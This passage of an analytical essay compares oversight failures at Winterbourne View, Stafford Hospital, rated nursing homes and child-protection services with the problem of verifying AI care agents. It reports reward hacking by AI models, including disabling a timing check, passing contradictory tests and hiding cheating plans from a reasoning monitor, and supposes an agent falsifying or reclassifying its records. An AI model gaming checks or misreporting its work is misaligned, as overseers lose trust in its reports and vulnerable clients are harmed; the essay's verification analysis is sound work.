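| Police contacts | 29 | Hospital staff, the council, patients and parents | One prosecution of a staff member |
| Emergency-department visits | 78 (76 by another count in the review) | Doctors and nurses elsewhere | They treated and discharged most patients |
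| Patients' written complaints | No reliable count | Patients | No evidence that the hospital dealt with them |
| Relatives' concerns | No reliable count | Families | Managers dismissed them |
| Whistleblower's email | 1 | A charge nurse | Several bodies read it and none acted effectively |

A safeguarding alert is a report that an adult may be suffering abuse or neglect. Of the 40 alerts, 27 concerned alleged abuse of patients by staff, 10 concerned incidents between patients, and 3 involved families. In 21 cases, neither the police nor a social worker saw the patient. The hospital investigated most of these cases itself, including 13 accusations against its own staff. At least five times, the council asked the hospital's managers to investigate and they never produced the report.

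Each alert was hard to judge alone. It was typically a patient's word against a support worker's, and any other witnesses usually worked for the hospital. Eight of the nine reports to the police about staff harming patients involved physical restraint, which is sometimes lawful, so an officer had to decide whether a particular hold had gone too far. The ninth was an assault that another member of staff had seen, and it led to the only prosecution. In another case, a woman repeated her accusation to a social worker and said she was scared of the staff member. The council closed the case almost six months later because there were no witnesses and the staff denied it. That decision was perhaps defensible for a single accusation, but the council made similar decisions about the same hospital for three years without considering the accusations together.

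Because most of the alerts came from the hospital, council staff took them partly as a sign of openness and grew more confident in it. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which has regulated health and social care in England since 2009, also thinks that a high number of alerts may mean that a service takes abuse seriously. A hospital that reports nothing could be very good or very bad. But the council also depended on the hospital for the information it used to interpret the alerts, including some that contained allegations against the hospital's own staff.

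An independent consultant examined 36 alerts about other services and found that the council's staff had handled them soundly on the whole, so general incompetence is a poor explanation for how they handled Winterbourne View. Winterbourne View was different because its patients came from elsewhere, so council staff had never met them outside an investigation. Staff also saw it as a hospital of last resort and seem to have expected little of it.

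### Patients nobody believed

Managers and visiting professionals often attributed patients' accusations to the patients' condition or wish to leave. A man whom Flynn calls Tom told his parents about abuse. They reported it, and the manager suggested that Tom would say anything to get home. Another patient phoned the police in distress one evening, then again a few minutes later. An officer spoke to a member of staff, who offered reassurance, and the police did not go to the hospital. They later conceded that they would probably have gone if a child had made the call.

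A listener who thinks that patients like Tom would accuse staff whether or not staff hurt them gives each accusation a likelihood ratio of 1. Twenty accusations then carry no more weight than one, since 1 multiplied by itself twenty times is still 1. More accusations can't correct the listener's initial mistake, and they may make things worse, because staff can describe a patient who complains often as someone who makes things up.

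The hospital also controlled whom patients could talk to. An independent advocate held a drop-in session every six weeks, but patients had to get an appointment through the nurse in charge. Relatives could at first visit rooms on the wards, but the hospital later confined them to a visitors' lounge. One family was told they could come at any time, then found they had to give notice. Some families saw their relatives improve, at least early on, so even attentive visitors had mixed evidence about the hospital.

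Doctors in the emergency departments could see patients' conditions for themselves without relying on the hospital, but they saw one patient at a time and had no system that showed them how many others had come from the same address. The visits included 27 for epileptic seizures, 18 for injuries or accidents and 14 for self-harm, but nobody had figures from similar hospitals to judge whether these numbers were high.

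### The charge nurse's email

On 11 October 2010 Terry Bryan, a charge nurse at Winterbourne View, sent the acting manager an email titled "I've had enough". He wrote that staff waited for incidents to develop so that they could restrain patients, and that some seemed to relish it. He also described a patient who had harmed himself and gone without treatment.

The acting manager sent the email to the council in late October, and the council sent it to the CQC on 29 November. Bryan wrote to the CQC himself on 6 December and phoned on 31 December. CQC staff did not recognise this as whistleblowing. They never contacted him, because they assumed his employer or the council was doing so. The council believed the acting manager was dealing with the matter. The council, the company and the CQC met on 1 February 2011, sixteen weeks after the email. They asked for an internal review but set no deadline.

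Sending the warning to more people therefore gave each of them a reason to leave the response to somebody else. The BBC, which also had the email, sent an undercover reporter to investigate. The nurse's evidence gave journalists a reason to choose this hospital over hundreds of others, though the reporter gets the credit for exposing Winterbourne View.

### What pooling the alerts would have added

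Flynn calls the case for combining the alerts, complaints, police visits and emergency records compelling. A rough calculation supports her, with an important exception. Suppose that over these years a well-run hospital of this kind would produce 15 accusations against staff, and an abusive one 30. (These two figures are invented.) If accusations arrive independently of each other, the likelihood ratio of seeing *n* of them is

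LR = (30/15)^*n* × e^−(30 − 15) = 2^*n* × e^−15.

The ratio rises above 1 only at the twenty-second accusation. At 27, the number the council received, it is about 41, which would raise a 5% suspicion of abuse to about 68%. That would easily justify sending someone to look. An official who sees only one accusation would remain far less suspicious, because even the well-run hospital produces 15.

The true ratio would be lower, because several accusations may come from one patient and so not be independent. Underreporting is a more serious problem. If the abusive hospital passes on only half of its accusations, the council should expect 15 from it as well, so the ratio is 1 whatever the count and pooling achieves nothing. Pooling therefore needs sources that the provider doesn't control, such as emergency visits and police call-outs. Data on staff turnover might also have helped. The hospital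 had 44 posts and employed more than 380 people in under five years, or more than eight for every post.

The hospital's files contained stronger evidence than anything the council saw. Castlebeck recorded 379 physical interventions in 2010 and 129 in the first three months of 2011, and Flynn considers both figures underestimates. One patient's records listed 286 incidents over about three years. Nobody in the company seems to have questioned these numbers, and neither the police nor the council knew the total.

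### What the inspectors looked at

Until April 2009 the regulator was the Healthcare Commission. Each year it asked private hospitals to assess themselves, and officials reviewed the answers at their desks. The law required a visit only once every five years. Officials concluded from Winterbourne View's first self-assessment, in June 2007, that it needed no inspection for 2007–08.

A separate body, the Mental Health Act Commission, did visit the hospital. It raised concerns about restraint and access to advocates in 2007, and later recommended an audit of how staff restrained patients. The hospital was not required to reply with a plan and did not send one. The two commissions had agreed to cooperate but shared no information about Winterbourne View. The CQC then replaced both of them. It had to register thousands of providers, and each of its inspectors was responsible for 40 to 55 of them.

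Inspectors did identify problems, and the hospital answered some of them with action plans. Officials accepted the plans as evidence of improvement, but the CQC later admitted that the failures had continued. A well-written action plan is weak evidence because a bad hospital can produce one about as easily as a good one. Flynn found that Castlebeck's policies and procedures were impressive on paper.

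After the BBC told Castlebeck what it had filmed at Winterbourne View, CQC inspectors visited the hospital on four days in May and June 2011 and found that it was failing ten essential standards. Staff told them there had been no complaints since 2009, but the inspectors found complaints recorded in patients' care notes. They also found that only 9 of 53 staff had received first-aid training. Castlebeck gave the review records for 25 staff, which showed that 21 of them had done the training. Some staff may have left or let their training lapse, but a reader would have drawn very different conclusions from the two sets of figures.

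These inspectors had a large advantage because they already knew that abuse had occurred. The company had also suspended the staff involved by then, so the inspectors mostly found traces of abuse in paperwork rather than seeing it happen. But much of that paperwork had existed for years, and earlier inspectors could have found many of the same traces if they had read the files for contradictions instead of checking that the files existed.

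### Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, concluded that appalling care persisted at Stafford Hospital between 2005 and 2008. Stafford was a public general hospital serving an English county town, and many of its patients had family at the bedside, so the problem was not limited to places that might seem small, remote and forgotten, like Winterbourne View.

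During those years, the trust that ran the hospital passed one check after another. The regional health authority, the Department of Health, and Monitor (the regulator of foundation trusts) all examined it and approved it to become a foundation trust, a type of NHS trust with more freedom to run itself. The Healthcare Commission, which relied heavily on NHS trusts to declare their own compliance with its standards, considered it largely compliant. Local scrutiny committees noticed no systemic failure either.

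Francis blames the board first, for concentrating on waiting-time targets, its finances and its application for foundation status instead of on providing acceptable care. This makes neglect harder to distinguish from betrayal. An overworked nurse who leaves a patient unwashed neglects him, but if the board keeps the ward short of nurses to improve its application, it betrays him by putting its own interest before his. An inspector on the ward would see the same unwashed patient in both cases.

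He also found that officials gave good news about the hospital more weight than bad, and that agencies failed to share their concerns and assumed someone else was responsible for acting. The last two failures are almost the same as those at Winterbourne View, which had different patients, a different owner and partly different agencies. Two cases, both chosen because they ended in scandal, can't show how often oversight fails like this, but they suggest that the problem wasn't due only to the peculiarities of one small hospital.

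### A death rate that depended on the hospital's records

Unlike Winterbourne View, Stafford had a statistic that should have raised the alarm. The health secretary who set up the public inquiry, Andrew Lansley, told Parliament that its mortality rates had been significantly above average since 2003. The measure at the centre of the dispute was the hospital standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths.

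A hospital's mortality ratio compares its actual deaths with the number analysts estimate from national data, given its patients' ages, diagnoses and other characteristics. A ratio of 100 is average. In 2007, the company Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for Stafford for the year 2005–06. The trust blamed its record-keeping, and academics at the University of Birmingham questioned whether such ratios measured the quality of care.

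Their doubts had some basis, because analysts calculate expected deaths from the hospital's own records. Suppose a hospital has 1,270 deaths against 1,000 expected, a ratio of 127. If its clerks begin to record more patients as receiving palliative care, the number of expected deaths rises. If it rises to 1,200, the ratio falls to 106 and the "excess" falls from 270 deaths to 70, though nobody's care has changed. Careless records can also make a decent hospital look dangerous.

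Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily at Stafford. That range came from comparing actual with expected deaths. Francis concluded in his first inquiry that it would be unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from such statistics, and the true figure remains unknown. Managers and regulators made a different mistake by treating doubts about the measure as a reason to relax. Although bad records might have produced the ratio of 127, it was still a good reason to read some patients' notes, which a reviewer could have done in weeks.

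According to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry, the truth came out mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining, though the mortality figures also helped. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died at the hospital, led a campaign called Cure the NHS. The board had not listened enough to patients or staff, and Lansley described its record on serious complaints as very poor.

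The campaign arguably pooled complaints in a way that no agency had. A hospital can attribute one bereaved daughter's complaint to grief and answer it with a letter, but it is much harder to explain away dozens of families who describe the same wards. These families had also seen the wards themselves, unlike relatives in the visitors' lounge at Winterbourne View. But the method is slow and depends on luck, since patients without families contributed nothing to it. Francis thought patients remained at risk even after the Healthcare Commission began to investigate, until it finished a year later.

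### The remedies since 2011

Flynn wanted frequent, thorough and unannounced inspections of hospitals like Winterbourne View. The government let the CQC appoint another 250 inspectors so that it could inspect most hospitals, care homes and home-care services at least once a year. The CQC also made unannounced visits to 150 services for people with learning disabilities. Inspectors took along "experts by experience", people who had used such services or cared for a relative who did. The inspectors had serious concerns but found no evidence of abuse on the same scale as at Winterbourne View, according to the Care Quality Commission's *CQC publishes report of investigation into concerns raised by Winterbourne View* (2012).

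Winterbourne View may have been unusually bad, or the visits may have missed similar abuse elsewhere. Suppose that on one shift in ten, staff do something an outsider would recognise as abuse. An inspector who is there for one shift has a 10% chance of seeing it, and four visits raise this to 34%. A reporter who works 15 shifts has a 79% chance. The inspector's real chances are lower, because staff behave better when they know an inspector is there. Arriving without notice stops a manager from preparing the files or bringing in extra staff, but staff still know they are being inspected once the visit begins.

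Later events make the pessimistic reading more plausible. In May 2019 *Panorama* broadcast undercover film of staff abusing patients at Whorlton Hall, a private hospital in County Durham for adults with learning disabilities and autism. The CQC had rated it good. The experts by experience might well notice humiliation that an official takes for routine, and patients might talk to them more freely. But the CQC didn't compare teams with and without them, so we can't tell from the 150 visits how much they added.

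Unannounced inspections also fail if they aren't carried out. Penny Dash, who led a government review of the CQC in 2024, found that it was carrying out far fewer inspections than before the pandemic and that about one in five of the services it could inspect had never received a rating. If a regulator promises annual visits, it is therefore worth checking whether it has the staff and budget to make them.

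The most hopeful change was a rise in whistleblowing. The Care Quality Commission reported that about 50 whistleblowers a month contacted it before Winterbourne View, and over 500 a month by 2012, after it had set up a team to follow up every contact. Publicity probably explains part of the rise, but many care workers evidently had concerns and needed somewhere to report them. Investigating ten times as many contacts also takes far more staff, and without them the new contacts could go without follow-up, as Bryan's email did.

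Covert observation has the best record in these cases, but it has drawbacks. The *Panorama* reporter deceived his colleagues, filmed patients, some of whom could not consent, and kept filming for weeks while the abuse went on. A regulator that did this routinely would have to decide how much abuse to watch before intervening. Visible cameras avoid the deception. The police suggested installing them in Winterbourne View's communal areas in 2009, because so many accusations had no independent witness. The idea was dropped because of concerns about patients' privacy and consent, who would see the recordings, and how long they would be kept. These objections were reasonable, but leaving patients alone with abusive staff probably did not protect their privacy any better.

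Someone also has to watch the recordings for them to protect patients. At Muckamore Abbey, a hospital in Northern Ireland for people with learning disabilities, cameras recorded staff mistreating patients in 2017, but investigators began to go through the footage only after a father pressed for answers about an assault on his son.

### Inspecting an AI agent's records

The woman with dementia and her son are exposed to several of the same failures. He has only the agent's Sunday summary to go on, so his position is roughly that of the relatives in the visitors' lounge. "Physiotherapy concluded" may be as uninformative as one Winterbourne View patient's notes, which said there had been no restraints recently, although the nursing and incident records showed none at all. The clinic's attendance list, the pharmacy's dispensing history and the bank statement would be better evidence, because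 the agent can't edit them.

The agent might also win trust by reporting its own mistakes. Council officials trusted Winterbourne View more because its manager kept reporting incidents. If the agent told the son every week about a late delivery or a double booking, it would seem candid, and he might worry less about the home-care firm it had chosen. Its reports should raise his confidence only if somebody has checked that they include serious errors as well as trivial ones.

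Warnings about the agent would probably be even more scattered than those about the hospital. The clinic would notice a missed appointment, a pharmacist would notice a late prescription, and a neighbour would notice that the woman no longer goes out. None of them would normally tell the others, and they may not know that an AI agent is involved. The same agent may serve 50,000 other households, each with one puzzling cancellation. Pooling these reports could work far better than it would in a hospital, because copies of the same model tend to share their faults more than support workers do. A public body would need to receive reports from clinics and families as well as the provider. Otherwise the provider could hold back half of them, as in the calculation above.

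A provider can log everything an AI agent does, which is a major advantage over hospitals. Most of what happened at Winterbourne View left no record except what staff chose to write. An agent's log can include every message it received, every payment it made and every instruction from its provider. If the clinic's renewal form arrived on 3 March and the agent never opened it, the log can show that neglect. Reading the logs of ordinary work also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the agent was not being tested at the time. Like the reporter's five weeks of filming on the ward, the logs show ordinary behaviour, but nobody has to let abuse continue to collect the evidence.

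If an agent betrays its beneficiary in 1% of its decisions, a random sample of 299 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one betrayal. Replaying the decisions with one fact changed, which inspectors could not do with events at Winterbourne View, can help a reviewer recognise a betrayal. The verifier can run the agent again on the same messages, removing only the referral fee, and see whether it still stops the physiotherapy. Repeating this many times lets the verifier separate the effect of the fee from chance.

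This works only if the provider has kept the same version of the model, its instructions and its memory, and if the log is complete. A provider that controls the log can leave things out, much as Castlebeck's staff did in their incident records, so an independent body should hold a copy that the provider can't alter. That copy would contain a sick woman's medical letters and bank details, which she can't agree to share. Her son could agree for her, but his instructions might be the ones the verifier most needs to read.

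## Nursing-home star ratings and child-protection targets: outcome measures under pressure

Inspectors spend only a few days a year in a care home. To judge the rest of the year, regulators use outcome metrics, which are meant to show how well residents are faring, and publish the results or pay homes according to them. These metrics work even if no resident notices a problem or complains. But once a home's income depends on a metric, its managers have a reason to improve the number as cheaply as they can, often by means other than better care.

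### How three stars become five

Since December 2008, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has rated American nursing homes from one to five stars. Families can look up the ratings on a website called Care Compare. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes three separate ratings that go into the overall one:

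- **Health inspections.** A team arrives unannounced, about once a year, and stays for several days. Each problem it finds earns penalty points, from 0 for a minor one to 175 for the most dangerous and widespread. In each state, the tenth of homes with the fewest points get five stars and the worst fifth get one.
- **Staffing.** CMS looks at nursing hours per resident and at how many staff leave.
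- **Quality measures.** These are 15 figures, such as the share of long-stay residents who have a fall with a major injury. Some come from insurance claims. Others, including the falls figure, come from assessments that the home's own staff fill in about each resident.

The overall rating starts from the inspection stars. A five-star rating for staffing adds one star, a five-star rating for quality measures adds another, and a one-star rating in either subtracts one. A home that inspectors rate as average, with three stars, can therefore advertise five.

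CMS has since made this harder. Homes once reported their own staffing, but now submit payroll data every quarter, which is harder to invent because wages also appear in other records. A home also now needs five stars for staffing to get the extra star, whereas four were enough until July 2022. CMS's *Care Compare Five-Star Ratings of Nursing Homes* (2026) shows a home in Malone, New York, with three stars for inspections, four for staffing, four for quality measures and three overall. Under the old rule, it would have had four overall.

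The inspection rating, which homes can't self-report, now counts only the two latest standard inspections instead of three. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that some older inspections were too old to be useful. The inspection budget has been flat since 2015, while complaint investigations have risen by more than 20%.

CMS also periodically raises the score that a home needs for each quality-measure rating, by half of the average improvement since the last change. It did so again in July 2026, according to *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh*, a notice from the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL. This limits rating inflation but penalises homes that report honestly. If the average score rises by 10 points because homes have learned to fill in the forms more favourably, the thresholds rise by 5. A home that reports honestly,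 and whose care hasn't changed, then loses 5 points relative to the thresholds.

### How much inflation in California?

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) studied 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013, before most of these changes. The share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, while inspection ratings stayed the same. This contrast shows very little because CMS grades inspections on a curve, which would have kept the spread of inspection stars the same however much care improved.

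The homes did have a financial motive, since three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day and five-star homes made $16.88. For a home with 87 residents, the sample average, the difference comes to about $200,000 a year. Some of that difference may not be due to the ratings, since a home with richer residents could both provide better care and make higher profits.

To separate inflation from real improvement, Han and colleagues first looked at later inspections. A home that has really improved should do better at its next inspection, but the correlation between homes' self-reported ratings and their next inspection results was slightly negative, at about −0.09. This suggests inflation but doesn't prove it, because inspectors also look at things the quality measures leave out, such as kitchens and residents' rights.

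Their better test used complaints that the state of California had collected. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five from inspectors averaged 2.4 complaints, and those with three from inspectors averaged 4.1. Homes with three stars both from inspectors and overall averaged 4.6, so a family could learn very little from the two extra stars. Han and colleagues pass over an exception. Among homes with four stars from inspectors, those that gained a fifth overall had significantly fewer complaints (2.8) than those that didn't (3.5 to 3.9), so they may well have earned that star.

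Complaint totals are far too low, since many residents have dementia. The test can still use them because it only compares homes with one another, and the differences are informative if roughly the same share of residents and relatives in each home can complain. A more serious problem is that the test counts complaints per home rather than per resident, which makes large homes look worse.

The well-known estimate that at least 6% of homes inflated their ratings comes from a third step. Han and colleagues selected 1,345 yearly records from homes they considered honest, because the homes' own reports had gained them no stars and they had fewer complaints than was typical of homes with similar reports. They used these records to estimate how a home's rating depends on factors such as its size, ownership and competitors, then calculated the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033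 records. The actual rating was higher in 184 of them (6.07%), or in 379 (12.5%) with a looser statistical threshold.

The 184 are 4.2% of all the records and 6% of the suspect ones, though NIHCM, a foundation that funded the research, summarises the result as at least 6% of nursing homes. The figure isn't really a minimum either, because some of the 184 may have really improved. The honest group by definition contains no home that gained a star, so the model had no example of a home that had earned one. Requiring few complaints also makes small homes more likely to be in the honest group, which may partly explain why large homes looked more likely to inflate. The study is good evidence that inflation happened, but not a precise measure of how much.

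### Falls that hospitals recorded and homes did not

The inspector general of the US health department could check nursing homes' reports against a better second source, hospitals' Medicare claims. If a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, and the home must separately file an assessment recording whether the resident fell and how badly they were hurt. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the two for the year to June 2023. Hospital records showed 42,236 falls with a major injury, and the homes had failed to report 18,369 of them.

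The hospital gains nothing from the home's star rating, so its bills are a fairly impartial record. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) found that most of the residents who fell had cognitive or functional impairments, so they could seldom have corrected the omissions themselves. People who receive care at home are no better protected. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that home health agencies left out 55% of such falls.

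The nursing homes that looked safest reported falls least reliably. Homes with published fall rates of 2% or less left out almost two-thirds of the falls that hospitals recorded, compared with about one-third at homes with rates of 5% or more. One large home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had a five-star rating.

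HHS OIG did not find out why homes left falls out. A home may not know how serious an injury is when the ambulance leaves, although it is supposed to correct the assessment later. Homes omitted 54% of falls among short-stay residents but only 27% among long-stay residents, and only the long-stay rate counts toward the stars, so the stars are less distorted than the headline figure suggests. Part of the pattern would appear even if every home forgot falls at random, because those that happened to forget the most would have the lowest published rates. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that homes with low rates omit falls on purpose, though a family choosing a home by its fall rate is misled either way.

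### When a good score is a warning

A nursing home may report a very low fall rate because it is safe or because it hides falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that one home in five hides most of its falls, that 60% of these homes publish a rate below 2%, and that 10% of candid homes do so because they are that safe. The likelihood ratio of a rate below 2% is then 0.60 / 0.10, or 6, and the chance that the home hides falls rises from 20% to 60%. A good score makes concealment more probable whenever homes that hide falls are more likely than candid homes to publish it.

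Even so, the home might have fewer falls than most. A home that publishes a rate of 1% and omits two-thirds of its falls has a true rate of 3%. One that publishes 6% and omits a third has a true rate of 9%. The first home is less honest but still three times safer, though the published rates suggest six times. This correction is rough because the omission rates cover only falls that led to a Medicare-paid hospital stay. But it weakens HHS OIG's suggestion that low published rates probably reflect missing reports rather than few falls, since they could easily reflect both. The stars also seem to carry some information about falls. AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a law firm's summary, notes that homes with fewer stars had higher fall rates in the hospital data.

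The obvious remedy is to count falls from hospital claims. CMS agreed to develop a measure that uses these claims and published the technical details in November 2025. HHS OIG still lists its recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027. Medicare plans to tie payments to the falls measure, and AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Issues FY27 SNF Final Payment Rule* still describes that measure as based on the homes' own assessments. CMS will audit some homes' medical records, but the homes write those too. It would be safer to fix the data before tying more money to it.

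### Deadlines and repeat abuse in child protection

Agencies that protect children serve people who may be too young or too frightened to say what is happening to them. In the 2000s, the English government required councils' social workers to finish an initial assessment of a child within 7 working days of a referral (10 from 2010), and a fuller "core" assessment within 35. It published how often each council met these deadlines.

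Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy at the London School of Economics, criticised these deadlines in *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), which the government had commissioned. She thought that councils cared too much about following procedures and too little about whether they were helping children, and she recommended abolishing the deadlines. A social worker could visit once, talk to the mother while the child sits beside her, and file the form on the tenth day, meeting the deadline without making anyone safer. A colleague who went back four times, until the child was willing to talk, would miss the deadline and look worse.

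Broadhurst and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, observed teams in five local authorities and found staff taking short cuts to keep up, such as judging referrals quickly on little information. The resulting figures could look reassuring. In late 2007 Ofsted, the English inspectorate, rated children's services in the London borough of Haringey as good, in an assessment that relied largely on data and documents. Peter Connelly, a toddler known to social workers, doctors and police, had died there that August after months of abuse.

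The deadlines were meant to limit delay, because a child can also come to harm while an assessment drags on. The government let eight councils try working without them. Emily Munro and Clare Lushey evaluated the trials in *The Impact of More Flexible Assessment Practices* (2012) and found that social workers valued the extra time with families, but that cases could drift without close supervision. The trials were too short to show whether children were safer. In 2013, the government replaced both deadlines with a single limit of 45 working days.

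American measures come closer to what matters. The federal government tracks repeat maltreatment, the share of children with a confirmed case of abuse or neglect who have another within 12 months. It also tracks how many children return to foster care within a year of leaving it for a family. But these figures depend on state and local agencies' own decisions. If 100 of 1,000 children are hurt and reported again, an agency that confirms 80 of the reports has a repeat rate of 8%, while one that confirms 40 has a rate of 4%, even though the same number of children were hurt.

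An agency can also lower its rate of return to foster care without making homes safer. It could persuade a mother to leave her child informally with a grandmother, an arrangement that Gupta-Kagan (2020) describes in *America's Hidden Foster Care System*. The child has lost her home again but hasn't entered foster care. Or the agency could send home only the children it is surest about and keep the rest in care longer, which may be right for some and wrong for others.

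Many states now send less serious reports down a separate track, where social workers offer help without deciding whether anyone abused the child. This is a reasonable policy, since parents may cooperate more when nobody accuses them. But a family on this track can't have a confirmed case, so the repeat rate can fall simply because more families are put on it. Randomised trials have found mixed results for the children. One in Minnesota found fewer new reports about families on this track, and one in Illinois found more. The evaluators were right to count new reports instead of confirmed cases, because new reports come largely from teachers, doctors and neighbours.

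### Four ways to improve a number

Leaving a broken hip off an assessment is false reporting, or at least has the same effect. False reporting is the simplest way to improve a number and the easiest to catch, because someone else usually has a record of what happened.

Reclassification keeps the event on file but moves it to a category that doesn't count. CMS publishes the share of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which are dangerous for people with dementia and which some homes use to keep residents quiet. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a normal treatment. A home can therefore sedate a woman with dementia and remove her from the figures by writing "schizophrenia" in her assessment. CMS began auditing these diagnoses in 2023, and a home with inaccurate ones drops to one star for quality measures for six months. In 2025, CMS calculated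 that checking both diagnoses and prescriptions against insurance claims would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. Not all of that increase reflects cheating, because the old measure missed drugs that residents received outside a seven-day window.

The third mechanism is selection of easier cases, and the best-known example comes from heart surgery. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations. Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that surgeons then operated on healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse, which could have happened even if all the published death rates were accurate.

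The last is neglect of what is not measured. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the government began publishing quality measures for nursing homes in 2002, homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. A measure can also reward harm directly. The woman whose agent cancelled her physiotherapy now spends more of the day in her chair, where she is less likely to fall. If the provider judged its agent by how often clients fell, the cancellation would count as a success.

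Checking reports against hospital claims would expose false reporting and some reclassification. It would help much less against selection and neglect, because the reported data in those cases may be accurate.

### What publishing the numbers has improved

Ratings can still be useful. In their research review *Two Decades of Nursing Home Compare*, Konetzka, Yan and Werner (2021) found modest but meaningful responses from both families and homes, although some of the improvement in scores was not real. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study by Werner and others, in which one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out and five-star homes gained more than 6%. If better-rated homes are better on average, residents benefit from this shift even when no home changes its behaviour.

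Antipsychotic drugs are probably the most encouraging case. The published rate of their use was about 24% in late 2011, before a national campaign to reduce it, and had fallen to 14.64% by 2025. Some of the drop came from false diagnoses of schizophrenia, but the corrected rate of about 17% is still well below 24%. The 2011 figure would probably also have been higher if CMS had used insurance claims then, so most of the decline looks real. It is less clear how much the campaign contributed. Maust and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2018) found that use of the drugs was already falling before the campaign began, and that use of mood stabilisers, which can also sedate people, went up.

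### Specification gaming by AI systems

AI systems also improve numbers without doing the work, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step the software needed to time the program properly. This is false reporting, much like the missing falls.

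In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks in which the automated tests contradicted the written instructions. An honest model would follow the instructions and fail the tests, so every pass was evidence of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. A perfect score here is the worst possible result, which makes this an extreme case of the problem with the suspiciously low fall rate.

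Newer models have replaced both of these, and the rates may be quite different now. But the problem resembles the one in nursing homes, and in one respect it is worse. A nursing-home manager has to think of the false diagnosis and persuade a nurse to write it down. When a provider trains its agent to score well on a metric, the agent may learn a similar trick by trial and error, without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it.

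### Metrics that would help to verify an agent

As with the Sunday summary, a verifier needs data that the agent doesn't write, such as the clinic's records. Even these are not enough if the agent can influence them, as when a clinic records "patient declined" because the agent said so.

Checking everything against a second source is usually too expensive, but a small random sample can reveal large omissions. If a home omits 43% of its serious falls, the chance that five randomly chosen falls all appear in its reports is 0.57⁵, or about 6%. The sample has to come from the second source. An auditor who picked five falls from the home's own reports and looked for the matching hospital bills would find all five, but learn nothing about the falls the home left out. Likewise, a verifier should start from the clinic's list of patients due for renewal and look for each one in the agent's log, because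 an agent that ignored the renewal form may have logged nothing.

Checks also have to be frequent enough to deter cheating. If two extra stars are worth $200,000 a year to a home, and it has a 1 in 50 chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Regulators seldom fine nursing homes that much. With AI agents, software could compare the agent's log with the pharmacy's records for every household every week, so the chance of detection could be high and a modest penalty could be enough.

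The verifier can discourage neglect of unmeasured work by choosing some of the measures after the work is done, so that nobody knows in advance which parts will count. METR's results suggest that hiding the measures reduces cheating. METR found cheating in about 30% of runs on a set of tasks where the models could see the scoring code, and in under 1% on another set where they generally could not. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to secrecy. Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating.

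Choosing measures afterwards has drawbacks. A provider can't improve what nobody has told it about, and families can't compare two agents that a verifier judged on different things. A hostile verifier could also choose measures unfairly. If there are 200 possible measures, and each has a 5% chance of making a loyal agent look bad, about ten will do so, and the verifier could publish only those. Drawing the measures by lot after the year ends, but before anyone has seen the results, would be fairer. The provider must also not train the agent on the chosen measures afterwards. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing the plan down.

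For the agent that looks after the woman with dementia, the four mechanisms and the checks against them might look like this:

| Mechanism | What the agent could do | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Record a physiotherapy session that never happened | The clinic's attendance list |
| Reclassification | Record a missed session as "declined by client" | Asking the carer who was there, in a random sample of such cases |
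| Selection of easier cases | Find reasons to turn away clients with advanced dementia | A list, kept by someone else, of everyone who applied |
| Neglect of what is not measured | Keep every appointment while she loses the ability to walk | A nurse's visit, using a test drawn by lot after the year ends |

The first check takes almost no effort because the clinic already keeps the list, but the last requires someone to visit her. A nurse can measure how far she walks, but no clinic or bank records whether she is frightened, lonely or content, so the verifier would have to ask her or someone who knows her.

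## Quality of life in dementia and childhood: what proxies report and what people say themselves

Quality-of-life questionnaires can get answers from people who would never think to complain, because an interviewer asks everyone the same questions. Quality of life here means how a person's health, mood, relationships and daily activities seem to them. Some people can't answer reliably, so researchers often pair the questionnaire with a version for a proxy, such as a son, a parent or a care worker.

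In dementia, DEMQOL asks people about their own quality of life, and DEMQOL-Proxy asks their carers. An interviewer asks the person 28 questions. According to *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*, a study that re-examined both questionnaires, those about emotions begin "Have you felt…" and the rest begin "How worried have you been about…". The answers run from "a lot" to "not at all". Because the question about memory asks how worried she is, a woman whose failing memory doesn't worry her loses no points for it. Her carer answers 31 similar questions as they think she would. DEMQOL suits mild to moderate dementia, while carers can fill in DEMQOL-Proxy at any stage. Another questionnaire, QOL-AD, has 13 items, such as physical health and doing chores. Its family version asks relatives for their own opinion rather than what they think the person would say.

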